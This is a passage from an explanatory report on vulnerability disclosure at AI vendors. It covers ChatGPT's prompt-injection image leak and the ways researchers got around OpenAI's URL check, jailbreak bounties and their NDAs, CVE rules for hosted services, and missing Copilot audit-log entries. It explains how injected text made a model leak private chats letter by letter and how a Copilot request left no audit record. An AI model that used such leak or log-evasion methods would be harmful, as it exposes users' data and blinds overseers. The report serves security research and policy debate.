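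OpenAI had no bug bounty yet, so Rehberger reported the leak by email on 9 April 2023. The bounty program it opened later that year covered infrastructure flaws, according to Cattell and colleagues. OpenAI decided not to fix the leak, according to Rehberger's *Advanced Data Exfiltration Techniques with ChatGPT* on Embrace The Red. Roman Samoilenko had found the same leak independently, according to SecurityWeek, and Willison (2023) linked to Samoilenko's version on 14 April, five days after Rehberger's report.

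Rehberger reported the same flaw in Bing Chat to Microsoft. In May 2023 Microsoft added a Content-Security-Policy header, which restricts the sites a page can load content from. This generally stopped Bing Chat from loading external images, regardless of the injected text.

OpenAI took much longer. Rehberger argued in Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* that a fix would have been cheap and simple in April but became harder with each month of delay, because more plugins (add-ons that other companies wrote for ChatGPT) relied on loading such images. On 23 September he sent OpenAI a draft about a stronger attack that used plugins to copy out whole conversations, and received only an automated reply.

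In December 2023, more than eight months after the report, OpenAI's web app began checking whether each image address was safe before loading it. Willison found this a bit weird, since OpenAI could have blocked all outside images. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* describes how Rehberger tested the check with 36 addresses, one for each letter and digit. Nine passed, so an attacker could still spell out short messages one image at a time. ChatGPT's iPhone app did not have the check.

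Rehberger reported a way around the check to OpenAI in October 2024. He asked for an update several times in the month before he published and got none, according to Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*. By then the leak was more serious, because ChatGPT could look up a user's past chats and an attacker could steal those too. The post opened the Month of AI Bugs in August 2025.

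OpenAI strengthened the check around the same time and later explained it in a paper, which Rehberger reviewed in early 2026 in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. ChatGPT now treats an address as safe if OpenAI's web crawler has already seen it or the user typed it into the chat. An address that ChatGPT made up from a private conversation fails the check. This nearly fixes the whole class of leaks, but attackers can still spell out private data using a set of addresses the crawler already knows, one for each letter. OpenAI acknowledges this in its paper, and Rehberger calls the change a significant improvement but not a complete solution.

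The check also has to cover every place where a link or image might load. ThreatCluster reports that Tenable's researchers got around the check by disguising malicious links as tracking links from Microsoft's search engine Bing. The security company PromptArmor found the image leak in the pages where developers review their applications' logs. OpenAI confirmed that flaw only after PromptArmor published it.

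### Interface changes and blocked prompts

| Flaw | Found | Reported | Details public | Vendor's change | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | No date given | Before publication | February 2023 | No class fix | The weakness itself |
| Jailbreak suffixes | No date given | Before publication | July 2023 | Blocks expected on printed examples | New suffixes from the same program |
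| Training data extraction | July 2023 | 30 August 2023 | 28 November 2023 | Filter on repeated tokens, seen January 2024 | Other repeats, until a later patch; memorised data |
| Theft of a model's final layer | October 2023 | December 2023 | March 2024 | Limits on combining two settings, by March 2024 | More expensive versions |
| Image leak in ChatGPT | By April 2023 | 9 April 2023 | By 14 April 2023 | Partial check, December 2023; stricter one around August 2025 | Small leaks |

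Microsoft's restriction on images works however an attacker phrases the injected text, because the browser enforces it without reading the prompt. Nor can an attacker use different wording to recover a score that the server no longer sends. A vendor can complete changes like these and the researcher who found the flaw can test them, so a deadline makes as much sense as it does for an ordinary bug. Ninety days is also long enough to build a filter for repeated words or known suffixes, but not to make it complete, because the filter depends on wording that the attacker chooses.

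Changing the interface may not fix the underlying weakness. Bing Chat stopped leaking data through images, but instructions on a web page could still make it give the user false information. Vendors may also hesitate to remove a feature that customers use, which can delay a repair for months, as it did with ChatGPT's images. Microsoft dealt with the same flaw in weeks, so the difficulty of the repair can't explain most of the eight months OpenAI took.

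It is less clear that a firm deadline would have hurried OpenAI. A deadline works by threatening publication, but OpenAI left the image leak open even though it was public within days of Rehberger's report. OpenAI did add a filter against repeated words within six weeks of Nasr and colleagues' paper. That paper attracted a good deal of attention, and the filter was easy to build, so either could explain the faster response.

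In three of the five cases, other people independently found the same flaw, or at least the trick behind it, before the first finders published or within days of their report. Five well-known cases are not a representative sample, but they fit Project Zero's experience of bug collisions. Anyone with a chat window could try the word-repeating trick, and by November 2023 ChatGPT had a hundred million users a week.

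## Bug bounty terms that restrict publication, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI opened its first bug bounty on 11 April 2023, two days after Johann Rehberger emailed the company about ChatGPT's image leak. Rehberger had accepted no terms, so he could decide alone when to publish. Researchers who report through a bounty usually give up some control over when they publish.

Outside a bounty, researchers mostly observe embargoes voluntarily, to protect users or to keep on good terms with the vendor. In a bounty, the vendor offers money, public credit and a safe harbor in exchange for following rules about publication, and a researcher who breaks the rules can lose all three. Some bounties also require a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a signed contract that lets the vendor sue a participant who talks.

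### OpenAI's 2023 bounty

OpenAI (2023) offered between $200 and $20,000 per finding and put the detailed rules on Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounties for vendors. Accounts of those rules differ. TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd* reports that the programme forbade researchers from publicly disclosing their submissions. Pringle (2023), in *OpenAI will pay you to join its ‘bug bounty program’*, quotes the rule, which required researchers to keep "vulnerability details confidential until authorized for release by OpenAI's security team". SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI teams with Bugcrowd to offer cybersecurity bug bounty program* (2023) reports that the team aimed to give that authorisation within 90 days of a report.

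Researchers could therefore publish only with OpenAI's permission. TechTarget's summary overstates the rule, though it was accurate for anyone who never got permission. Unlike Project Zero's deadline, the 90 days were only a target for OpenAI's reply, so a researcher who had heard nothing after 90 days still needed permission to publish.

Early rewards were modest. Pringle found that OpenAI had accepted 14 flaws within a day or so and paid an average of $1,287.50, with most payments between $200 and $300. OpenAI promised credit only for a unique vulnerability that led it to change its code or configuration. If OpenAI decided not to fix a flaw, the researcher therefore got no credit, and the quoted rule did not release them from secrecy.

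Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty and now runs the company Luta Security, objected to this at the time. She told TechTarget that flaws a vendor chooses not to fix can still be dangerous, so the public should hear about them. She also said the best researchers refuse to sign NDAs without guaranteed pay. OpenAI declined to discuss its disclosure practices with TechTarget.

The rule did not cover most research on the models themselves. OpenAI excluded the content of prompts and responses from the bounty because model safety issues were "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". It asked people to report those issues through a separate form. In effect, OpenAI paid researchers to stay silent about flaws it could probably repair, and waiting for the repair is reasonable in those cases. The company had paid for 409 security vulnerabilities by March 2026, according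 to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*.

OpenAI makes a narrower request in its policy on CVE identifiers, where it asks reporters not to share details while it is working on a fix. On a plain reading, that request lapses if OpenAI decides not to fix the flaw. The 2023 bounty rule would still have applied in that case.

### Invitation-only bounties for jailbreaks

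Vendors later began paying for some of the jailbreaks that their public bounties excluded. They mainly wanted universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards on a wide range of harmful requests. Someone seeking help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon would need many answers, so a jailbreak that works once is much less useful to them.

In August 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks of safeguards it had not yet released. It had already been paying invited researchers for safety issues in its public models, according to Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) overlooked this earlier scheme when it reported that no technology company then had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in chatbot outputs. Both bounties ran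 on HackerOne.

The maximum bounty rose to $25,000 in May 2025, when Anthropic invited researchers to attack a new version of its classifiers, separate models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs for weapons information. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) explains that the company kept the group small so it could give participants timely feedback. After that round ended, Anthropic moved the participants to a new bounty covering Claude Opus 4, which it released that month.

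OpenAI started similar bounties in 2025. Its *Bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to find one prompt that got answers to all ten of its biological and chemical questions. The company repeated the offer for GPT-5 that August and for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The GPT-5.5 bounty had five questions. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the reward to $50,000.

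The secrecy terms hardly changed as the rewards grew. The July 2025 rules put all prompts, completions (the model's answers), findings and communications under NDA. OpenAI's *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025) and *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) repeat this wording, and participants in the permanent programme must also sign an NDA. Because the NDA covers communications, a participant whose report OpenAI rejected or ignored apparently can't tell anyone about that.

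Anthropic's agreement is similar, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), which quotes a clause against disclosing "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones) outside of the Program without express consent". Because the clause covers resolved issues, it restricts disclosure for longer than an ordinary embargo, which ends when the issue is fixed or soon afterwards.

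The pay may look generous, but few people earn it. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives a top reward of $26,000 and works this out as $520 an hour, on the assumption that a skilled tester needs about 50 hours to find a high-quality universal jailbreak. In an earlier public challenge, 339 people got past similar safeguards on the first of eight questions, and four of them answered all eight. With the same odds, a $26,000 prize would be worth

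$26,000 × 4 / 339 ≈ $307

to the average participant. Vendors choose experienced people for their bounties and sometimes pay for partial success, so the real figure is probably higher. Still, most participants can expect to sign away publication for little or no money, which is what Moussouris had complained about in 2023.

### Public programmes in 2026

On 25 March, OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty that covers prompt injection and pays up to $7,500. A prompt injection qualifies if the attacker's text can hijack a victim's agent and make it leak sensitive information or do something harmful at least half the time. The announcement has no rule on publication, but according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the programme follows the same rules as the security bounty, with some additions. Researchers therefore probably still need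 OpenAI's authorisation to disclose their findings.

The 50 percent threshold makes reports easier for OpenAI to reproduce but excludes some serious attacks. An injected email that works 30 percent of the time has an 83 percent chance of working at least once in five independent tries, and an attacker can send more than five emails. It is unclear whether a researcher may publish such an attack once OpenAI rules it out of scope.

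Jailbreaks remain outside the Safety Bug Bounty, except in the private campaigns. OpenAI will consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". This is close to its reasoning in 2023, and it means that reports of general weaknesses in the model usually don't earn money.

Anthropic opened its main bounty to the public on 7 May 2026. It covers flaws in the company's infrastructure and code but not jailbreaks, which researchers can report by email. In the policy, Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish but asks them not to tell anyone that a flaw even exists until it gives written permission. The policy refers researchers to HackerOne's general disclosure guidelines but sets no time limit of its own, so the right to publish has little practical value if Anthropic never replies.

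Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) already contained the request for silence in almost the same wording. The bounty replaced an unpaid reporting programme, which Anthropic (2026) closed the same day. Under the old terms, Anthropic had also promised to work "expeditiously" with researchers towards timely and safe disclosure. The new terms offer the chance of payment but omit this promise, which was the company's only commitment to timely disclosure.

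Anthropic's bounty also pays only once for all vulnerabilities that come from the same underlying issue. In May 2026, Anthropic was preparing a broader fix for ways around the permission prompts in Claude Code, its programming tool, and warned that it would probably close new reports as duplicates if the fix would cover them. This is a sensible use of a bounty budget, because fixing the underlying issue is worth more than paying for many variants. But a researcher who finds a new variant may get nothing and still have to keep it secret until Anthropic finishes the fix, for which it has given no date.

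Anthropic offered its most open terms in July 2026, when it invited security researchers to an unpaid programme for submitting cyber jailbreaks, which get its model Claude Fable 5 to help with hacking. Anthropic had restored access to the model on 1 July, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5*, after a dispute with the US government over a reported jailbreak took it offline. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that anyone can take part without an NDA, publish after coordinating the date with Anthropic, and report the same jailbreak to other vendors.

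| Programme | Who may join | What it covers | Who decides the publication date | May other vendors be told? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI bug bounty, April 2023 | Public | Security flaws, but not model content | OpenAI, which aimed to authorise release within 90 days | Apparently only once OpenAI authorises release |
| Anthropic jailbreak bounties, from 2024 | Invited researchers | Universal jailbreaks, mainly for CBRN weapons | Anthropic, by express consent | Unclear |
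| OpenAI bio bounties, from July 2025 | Accepted applicants and invited researchers | Universal jailbreaks for biological risks, and at first chemical ones | OpenAI, under the NDA | Unclear |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty, March 2026 | Public | Prompt injection and other abuse, but not jailbreaks | Probably OpenAI, under its security bounty's rules | Not stated |
| Anthropic public bounty, May 2026 | Public, except people under US sanctions | Infrastructure and code, but not jailbreaks | Anthropic, by written confirmation | Yes, about similar flaws in their own services |
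| Anthropic cyber jailbreak programme, July 2026 | Public | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Researcher and Anthropic together | Yes |

### What the danger of publication justifies

Vendors have a good reason to want some secrecy. In its safeguards report, Anthropic says its main worry is a universal jailbreak that anyone could find online and use to get sustained help with a CBRN weapon. Anthropic applies the same reasoning in a draft severity scale it published for cyber jailbreaks. A technique scores highest for discoverability if it is already public, and zero if it takes months of specialist work to find or if a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential.

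Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave accept this reason but think the NDAs go well beyond it. Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, an AI safety research programme, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests unreleased models for several vendors. They argue that the agreements leave someone who finds a jailbreak with two bad choices, staying silent indefinitely or posting it on social media. In their view, the terms protect vendors' reputations more than the public.

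Until a vendor has fixed a jailbreak, its reason for restricting publication supports keeping nearly all details of the technique secret. Anthropic says it can often fix a jailbreak by adjusting its classifiers within one to ten days, while attacks that expose a more basic weakness may need weeks or months of work. In one test, Anthropic had language models write variations on earlier jailbreaks and trained a classifier on them. The success rate of later attacks fell from 11 percent to 0.53 percent. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, though deployment could add days.

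Those results come from a single collection of attacks, which Anthropic split by date, so they are weaker evidence about wholly new techniques. The retrained classifier also blocked more harmless questions, with false alarms on one set of biology questions rising from 17.9 to 21.5 percent. Even so, an embargo of about 90 days would be long enough for the quick repairs and some of the slower ones. A vendor could ask for an extension when it needs one, so these repairs don't require an agreement with no end date.

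A jailbreak can still be risky to publish in full after it is fixed. Instructions for making a weapon remain useful after the model stops producing them, and a slightly altered prompt might get past the new defence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would therefore let NDAs continue to cover harmful outputs and full prompts, but let researchers describe their work at a high level after the fix or after a reasonable period. They also want exceptions so that researchers can notify governments and other affected vendors.

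One objection is that even a high-level description may reveal the method, since many jailbreaks rest on an idea that fits in a sentence and a skilled reader could work out the rest. A vendor could reasonably check drafts for this, provided it had to answer by a set date. The objection is weaker for facts that don't describe the method, such as that a researcher broke a certain model's safeguards in May and the vendor took six weeks to respond. Anthropic disclosed that its bounty and other testing had found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks. If the company can safely publish that, participants could probably say as much about their own findings.

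The danger of misuse is an argument for telling other vendors, because a universal jailbreak may work on several companies' models, and those companies can't block an attack they don't know about. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the NDAs leave it unclear whether a participant may warn other vendors. Anthropic promises never to restrict reports to other organisations about similar ordinary flaws, so restricting such reports for the most dangerous jailbreaks would be odd.

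An NDA also binds only the people who sign it. Anyone else who discovers the same jailbreak can post it, and independent discovery was common in the cases of 2023 and 2024. If someone does, the NDA would stop the original finder from commenting on a technique that was already public. Anthropic, at least, takes this possibility seriously enough to accept reports of universal jailbreaks found on social media.

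Some other reasons for secrecy have nothing to do with weapons. Anthropic gave its early participants access to unreleased safeguards, and companies commonly ask testers to keep unreleased products confidential. That reason ends at release, so it does not apply to OpenAI's continuing bounty on models that the public already uses. A blanket NDA is also easier to enforce than one that permits high-level descriptions, because lawyers can argue over what counts as high-level. This helps the vendor but hurts the public when it can't learn how often safeguards fail.

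Danger alone doesn't easily explain why Anthropic's two jailbreak programmes have different publication terms. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the open terms for cyber jailbreaks to outside pressure, because the company needed to show a credible process after the government intervened over Fable 5. The timing fits, but the cyber programme also pays nothing, so Anthropic had less to offer in return for confidentiality. Anthropic may also consider a leaked recipe for a biological weapon worse than most hacking help, although that would explain a longer embargo better than an indefinite one.

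Little evidence shows how many researchers the NDAs drive away. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite mostly critical comments about the GPT-5.5 bounty on Hacker News, a technology forum, including one from a user who was interested in the area but thought an NDA was a lot to ask. They also quote Moussouris asking why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation about its own faults, particularly without a guarantee of payment. Commenters are not a representative sample, and vendors have not published figures on how many applicants refuse to sign.

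OpenAI and Anthropic still offer more than their competitors. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they have. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may discourage vendors from acknowledging such reports, because a written record could later help show negligence. They have no direct evidence that this explains SpaceXAI's lack of a further reply.

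Their proposals for individual vendors include year-round reporting and a public standard for grading severity, with appeals to an independent expert. In the longer term, they want a third-party clearinghouse to handle submissions. Grading also affects publication, because a vendor that both scores a jailbreak and controls what its finder may say can understate the problem and keep the finder from objecting publicly.

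### Safe harbor for research on models

A bounty's safe harbor can matter more to a researcher than the money, because testing a model for harmful outputs often breaks the vendor's usage policy. In 2024, AI researchers called on vendors to adopt a safe harbor for good-faith research on their models. Vendors have since extended their programmes to more of this research, but the protection remains uneven.

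In its February 2025 policy, Anthropic offered a safe harbor, promising not to take legal action over research that followed its rules, but the policy did not cover red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) or other adversarial testing of models. The public bounty of May 2026 still excludes jailbreaks. In both policies, Anthropic invites people to email it jailbreaks, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave overstate the problem when they say outsiders have nowhere to report the most dangerous ones directly. They are right that the safe harbor may not clearly protect someone who reports a jailbreak this way.

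OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty expanded authorised research by accepting prompt injection. If the program carries over the security bounty's safe harbor along with its other rules, researchers who test OpenAI's agents for prompt injection now have a clearer promise of safe harbor than they did in 2023. Most jailbreak research is still outside the program's scope. The AI safe harbor field in HackerOne's record of Anthropic's bounty was blank in May 2026, though it may simply not have been filled in.

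Even within scope, the promise depends heavily on Anthropic, which decides "in our sole determination" whether a researcher acted in good faith and followed the policy, including its request for silence. The promise covers only legal action, and the policy makes no commitment about suspending the researcher's account. A researcher who publishes after months without a reply therefore takes a risk that is hard to estimate.

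It is also unclear whether these safe harbors allow disclosure deadlines. SiliconANGLE reported in 2023 that OpenAI would deny safe harbor to anyone who used threats or similar tactics to get a response. Anthropic requires reports to be "unconditional" and forbids threats to disclose a flaw irresponsibly. A vendor could call it a condition when a finder announces that the details will come out in 90 days, as Project Zero does with every report, even though the finder is not demanding money. Anthropic's 2025 policy asked researchers to include any publication plans in their reports, which suggests that naming a date was acceptable. The May 2026 bounty does not ask for this.

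## CVE identifiers and public advisories for hosted AI services, 2019 to 2026

A vendor can fix a hosted service without telling anyone, because customers have nothing to install. The public may then learn of the flaw only if the vendor issues an advisory or a CVE identifier, or if the researcher publishes, which bounty terms often restrict. CVE rules now cover more of these flaws than they did in 2019, but in most cases vendors still decide whether to assign an identifier.

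### How a flaw gets an identifier

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in effect since 25 August 2026, give the first chance to assign an identifier to the CNA whose scope best fits the product, usually the vendor. Someone who finds a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, would therefore ask Microsoft for an identifier. If Microsoft agrees that the flaw is a vulnerability, it can reserve one while it works on the fix. It later publishes a record that names the product, describes the flaw and links to a public source about it.

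A researcher can challenge a vendor's refusal to assign a CVE identifier. If the flaw is already public, the vendor has 72 hours to respond. If it refuses or doesn't reply, a supervising organisation called a Root decides whether the flaw is a vulnerability. If it is, the Root must have another CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) assign an identifier within 72 hours. If the flaw is still secret and the vendor denies that it is a vulnerability, the researcher has to open a dispute. Researchers therefore get a firmer timetable if they publish the flaw than if they keep it secret.

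Once a record is public, other databases copy it within hours. CIRCL's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), a page from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, collects the copies of one record, CVE-2026-24307. Microsoft published the record late on 22 January 2026. It reached the US National Vulnerability Database within half an hour and GitHub's advisory database within two hours. CISA soon added an assessment, which listed no known exploitation, and a Russian database had an entry by 27 January. Many companies run scanners that check their software against such databases and alert staff to matches. The CVE number also lets strangers confirm that they mean the same flaw.

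### Rules for flaws that customers cannot patch

A flaw in a hosted service may leave no public trace if the vendor repairs it without saying so. Outsiders can often work out what a vendor repaired in installed software by comparing the old version with the new one, but they can see only a hosted service's behaviour, which can change for many reasons.

For several years, the CVE rules meant that a flaw fixed on a vendor's own servers normally got no identifier. Microsoft said in 2022 that the CVE programme had changed its rules in 2019 to allow for cloud flaws. Under the programme's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Rules*, a CNA could assign an identifier to a flaw in its own hosted service if customers or other companies had to act to resolve it. No CNA could assign one to a flaw in a hosted service it did not own, so if the vendor had quietly repaired its servers, a researcher could not get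 an identifier from anyone else.

The programme reasoned that an identifier exists to help two or more parties communicate about a vulnerability, so a CNA should not assign one where it would not help. This makes sense if nobody has an interest in the flaw after it is fixed. Microsoft followed the same approach, using identifiers for cloud flaws when it wanted customers or the industry to act. It preferred to notify affected customers directly about security and privacy incidents. A direct notice is more useful than a catalogue entry to someone whose data an attacker has taken, but they receive one only if the vendor knows they were affected and decides to tell them.

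In August 2024, the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) replaced the old test. A CNA should now disclose a flaw and assign it a CVE identifier if the flaw could cause significant harm, or if anyone besides the vendor needs to act or assess their own risk. A flaw can therefore qualify even if customers have nothing to install. The current edition keeps this test and forbids CNAs from basing the decision solely on the type of technology, with cloud services and artificial intelligence among its examples. It also recommends assigning an identifier whether or not a fix exists, which suits flaws that a vendor can mitigate but not fully fix.

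However, the programme defines "should" as a recommendation, so a vendor can still decline. The programme also requires the tag "exclusively-hosted-service" on records that concern only hosted services. According to the CVE Program's *CVE CNA Workshop Meeting Notes 2024* (2024), the tag also fits a flaw that is in the online version of a product such as Word but not in the installed version.

Most jailbreaks probably fall outside these rules. CNAs should not normally count getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection technique as a vulnerability, and a filter for harmful prompts fits that description. A prompt injection that leaks a user's files is different because it harms confidentiality, whatever filter it got past. In 2025, Microsoft assigned a CVE identifier to EchoLeak, an attack of this kind on Copilot.

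### What the vendors promise

In June 2024, Microsoft promised to issue CVE identifiers for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers don't need to take any action. Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* presents this as a break with the industry's usual silence about such flaws, and emphasizes the word "or" in the CVE Program's new test. The promise is narrower than the test because it covers only flaws Microsoft rates critical.

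In late 2024 Microsoft published CVE records for three flaws in its hosted services, including one in Copilot Studio, its tool for building custom AI assistants. Attackers had already exploited another, in Microsoft's website for business partners, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Patches Exploited Vulnerability in Partner Network Website*. Microsoft confirmed the exploitation but would not share any details, so partners could learn that someone had used the flaw but not whether it had affected them.

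SecurityWeek's *Google Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities* reports that Google Cloud made a similar promise later that year, also for critical flaws and with the same tag. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* for 2026 list a flaw that could have let a logged-in attacker take over another customer's repository in three products, including Colab Enterprise, a service for writing and running code. Google assigned the flaw an identifier and told customers they did not need to act.

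Google sometimes publishes a bulletin without a CVE identifier for less serious flaws. In September 2025, Google Cloud announced that it had fixed several flaws, which it rated high severity, in Looker Studio, a tool for making reports from data. It listed no CVE identifier but named the features through which someone could have accessed other people's data, including one that lets users ask questions about their data in a chat. It said it had found no evidence of exploitation.

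Under its policy of 20 November 2025, OpenAI generally assigns CVE identifiers to flaws in software it distributes but generally does not reserve them for server-side issues. ChatGPT runs mainly on OpenAI's servers, so many of its flaws would get no identifier. The policy also excludes jailbreaks, misconfigurations and anything OpenAI's own security processes find. To qualify, a flaw must be exploitable and important.

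This policy seems to conflict with the rule against deciding solely on the type of technology. OpenAI could reply that "generally" allows exceptions, and it may well make one for a severe breach. If it makes no exception, a researcher who has published a flaw can now take the case to a Root, which the older rules did not allow for hosted services.

According to Callahan's *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (2026), Anthropic became a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) on 28 July 2026. Its scope covers the software, services and open-source projects it develops, maintains or distributes, so it can assign CVE identifiers to flaws in the hosted versions of Claude. Radical Notion's *Anthropic Vulnerabilities* counts 39 published records for the company's products since 2025, including one flaw attackers are known to have exploited.

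The disputes over Anthropic's practice mostly concern Claude Code, which users install. Machine Brief's *Silent Fixes in Claude Code Reveal AI Security Gaps* reports that Anthropic fixed two flaws in the sandbox that limits the tool's network connections, but published neither a CVE identifier nor an advisory. The researcher Aonan Guan had reported the flaws, one of which could have let attackers steal credentials. If this account is right, failing to publish them is harder to defend than it would be for a hosted service, because users had an update to install.

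In another case, a CNA withdrew CVE-2026-35022, an identifier for Claude Code. According to the rejection notice, reproduced by the vulnerability database Vulners, the tool's help text already described the behaviour and warned people to use that mode only in trusted folders. Anthropic's record on flaws in its hosted services is harder to judge, because any flaw it fixed without an identifier or an advisory would not be counted.

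An August 2026 addition to the CVE rules requires a CNA to offer a way to request an identifier without accepting terms that would restrict the work of assigning and publishing it. A CNA that doesn't offer this option loses its right to decide first, and the researcher can go to another CNA. OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties both require the company's permission to publish, so neither company can make its bounty the only route to an identifier.

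### The gap in Copilot's audit log

The best-documented dispute over a silent server-side fix began on 4 July 2025. Zack Korman, of the security training company Pistachio, was building a feature that relied on Microsoft 365's audit log, which shows companies who opened which file. When someone asks Copilot to summarise a file, the log should record that Copilot opened it on that person's behalf. Korman noticed some of these entries were missing.

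If a user asked Copilot to summarise a file and leave out the link to it, the audit log stayed empty. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*, Korman's account of the case, reports that this worked on any file. An employee leaving for a competitor could use it to read documents without a record, and ordinary users could trigger it by accident. Korman reported the flaw to Microsoft the same day.

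Microsoft marked the report as "reproducing" on 7 July. Three days later, Korman went to collect more evidence and found that Copilot's behaviour had changed. Under Microsoft's published process, work on a fix starts only after the "reproducing" stage, and Korman worried that the company would now claim it could not reproduce the flaw. When Korman asked what was happening, Microsoft changed the status to "develop" without explaining.

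On 2 August Microsoft told Korman that the full fix would come out on 17 August and that publication could follow the next day. It would not assign an identifier. Microsoft first said that identifiers are for fixes customers have to install, which had been its policy before June 2024. Korman replied with a link to the current policy. Microsoft then explained that it had rated the flaw "important" rather than "critical", a rating it had not mentioned before. Korman accepted that this was consistent with the policy but disagreed with the policy.

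In a call on 14 August, Microsoft told Korman that it did not plan to tell customers either. Korman objected in the call and in writing, and published the account later that month. According to an update to the post, Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had found and disclosed the same flaw a year earlier. Bargury had also described it in a talk, but Korman did not know about it when reporting the flaw. A public record might have connected the two reports and made it harder for Microsoft to leave the flaw open.

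Microsoft's side is known mainly from its replies to Korman and its general policies. It fixed the flaw in 44 days, about half the usual 90, and let Korman publish the day after. The fix reached every customer at once. Korman doesn't describe anyone opening a file without permission, which may be why Microsoft rated the flaw below critical. Microsoft also needs a cutoff, and one based on severity ratings is easy to apply consistently.

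The fix did not correct logs that were already wrong, which weakens this position. For example, a hospital might use the log to establish who had opened a patient's file. It could trust entries made after 17 August, but the lack of an earlier entry did not prove that nobody had opened the file. Korman raises the same problem for companies covered by HIPAA, the US law on health data, and for lawsuits in which a log is evidence. The CVE Program recommends disclosure, whatever the severity, when organisations like these have to assess their own risk, but Microsoft's threshold covers only critical vulnerabilities.

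A disclosure deadline would not have changed Microsoft's decision, because Microsoft would have met it. Customers learned about the gap only because an outsider had found it and was free to write about it. If Korman had not wanted to publish, or if Microsoft's own staff had found the flaw, customers would probably still not know. Since August 2026, if a vendor agrees that a vulnerability exists but will not assign it a CVE identifier, the researcher has been able to ask a CNA of last resort to assign one without opening a dispute.

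### Copilot Studio's missing log entries

On 29 August 2025, less than two weeks after the audit-log fix, researchers at the monitoring company Datadog found a related gap. Copilot Studio did not log some of the changes that administrators can make to an AI agent, although Microsoft's documentation listed them as logged. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Knowles, 2026) names four such changes: changing how users log in to an agent, changing the settings that record its conversations, sharing it with more colleagues and publishing a new version.

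Together, these gaps could have hidden data theft. Someone with permission to edit an agent could remove its login requirement, turn off conversation logging and publish the changes. They could then question the agent anonymously from outside the company and extract its data. Security staff would not see the changes or the conversations.

Datadog reported the problem on 2 September. Microsoft reproduced it, rated it important and was logging all four events by 5 October. In November, Datadog tested again and found that two of them were no longer being logged. Microsoft scheduled another fix for 15 January, after which one of the two was logged intermittently. On 2 March 2026, Microsoft said its engineers could not reproduce the fault. Knowles published on 10 March, more than six months after the report, while logging of both events was still unreliable.

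A customer of a hosted service would struggle to notice a relapse like this. A company using installed software can check that it has the repaired version and stay on it, but Microsoft could change its hosted service at any time. A customer who had read in October that logging worked would have had little reason to test it again. Datadog found the relapse only because it repeated its original tests.

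Knowles also explains that customers can search other logs for people who signed in to Copilot Studio, created or deleted agents, or used certain APIs during the affected weeks. This won't recover the missing entries, but it gives investigators a list of people whose activity may deserve a closer look. Customers could have used this advice as soon as Microsoft confirmed the gap in September.

### Noise and past exposure

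The main argument against assigning CVE identifiers to these flaws is that security teams already receive too many records. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) cites a count by Jerry Gamblin, an engineer at Cisco, of 174 new records a day in 2026, up from 132 in 2025. Spending five minutes on each would take more than 14 hours a day. The problem has since grown, partly because AI models now find many flaws. Epoch AI found that the number of high- and critical-severity records in June 2026 was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before April.

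Teams that handle this many records depend on filters, and flaws in hosted services should be among the easiest to filter out. Microsoft added a column to its security guide that shows whether customers need to act, and changed its data feed so that companies can automatically exclude records that require no action. Teams interested only in patches can ignore every record with the hosted-service tag.

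But the filter works only if other databases copy the tag. The US National Vulnerability Database kept it on the Copilot record of January 2026. GitHub's copy has the severity score of 9.3 out of 10 but neither the tag nor Microsoft's note that customers need not act. The Russian entry gives a software update as the remedy, although no customer can install one. Staff who rely on either copy could waste time looking for a patch. The databases could prevent this by copying one more field, so vendors don't need to stop issuing records to avoid it.

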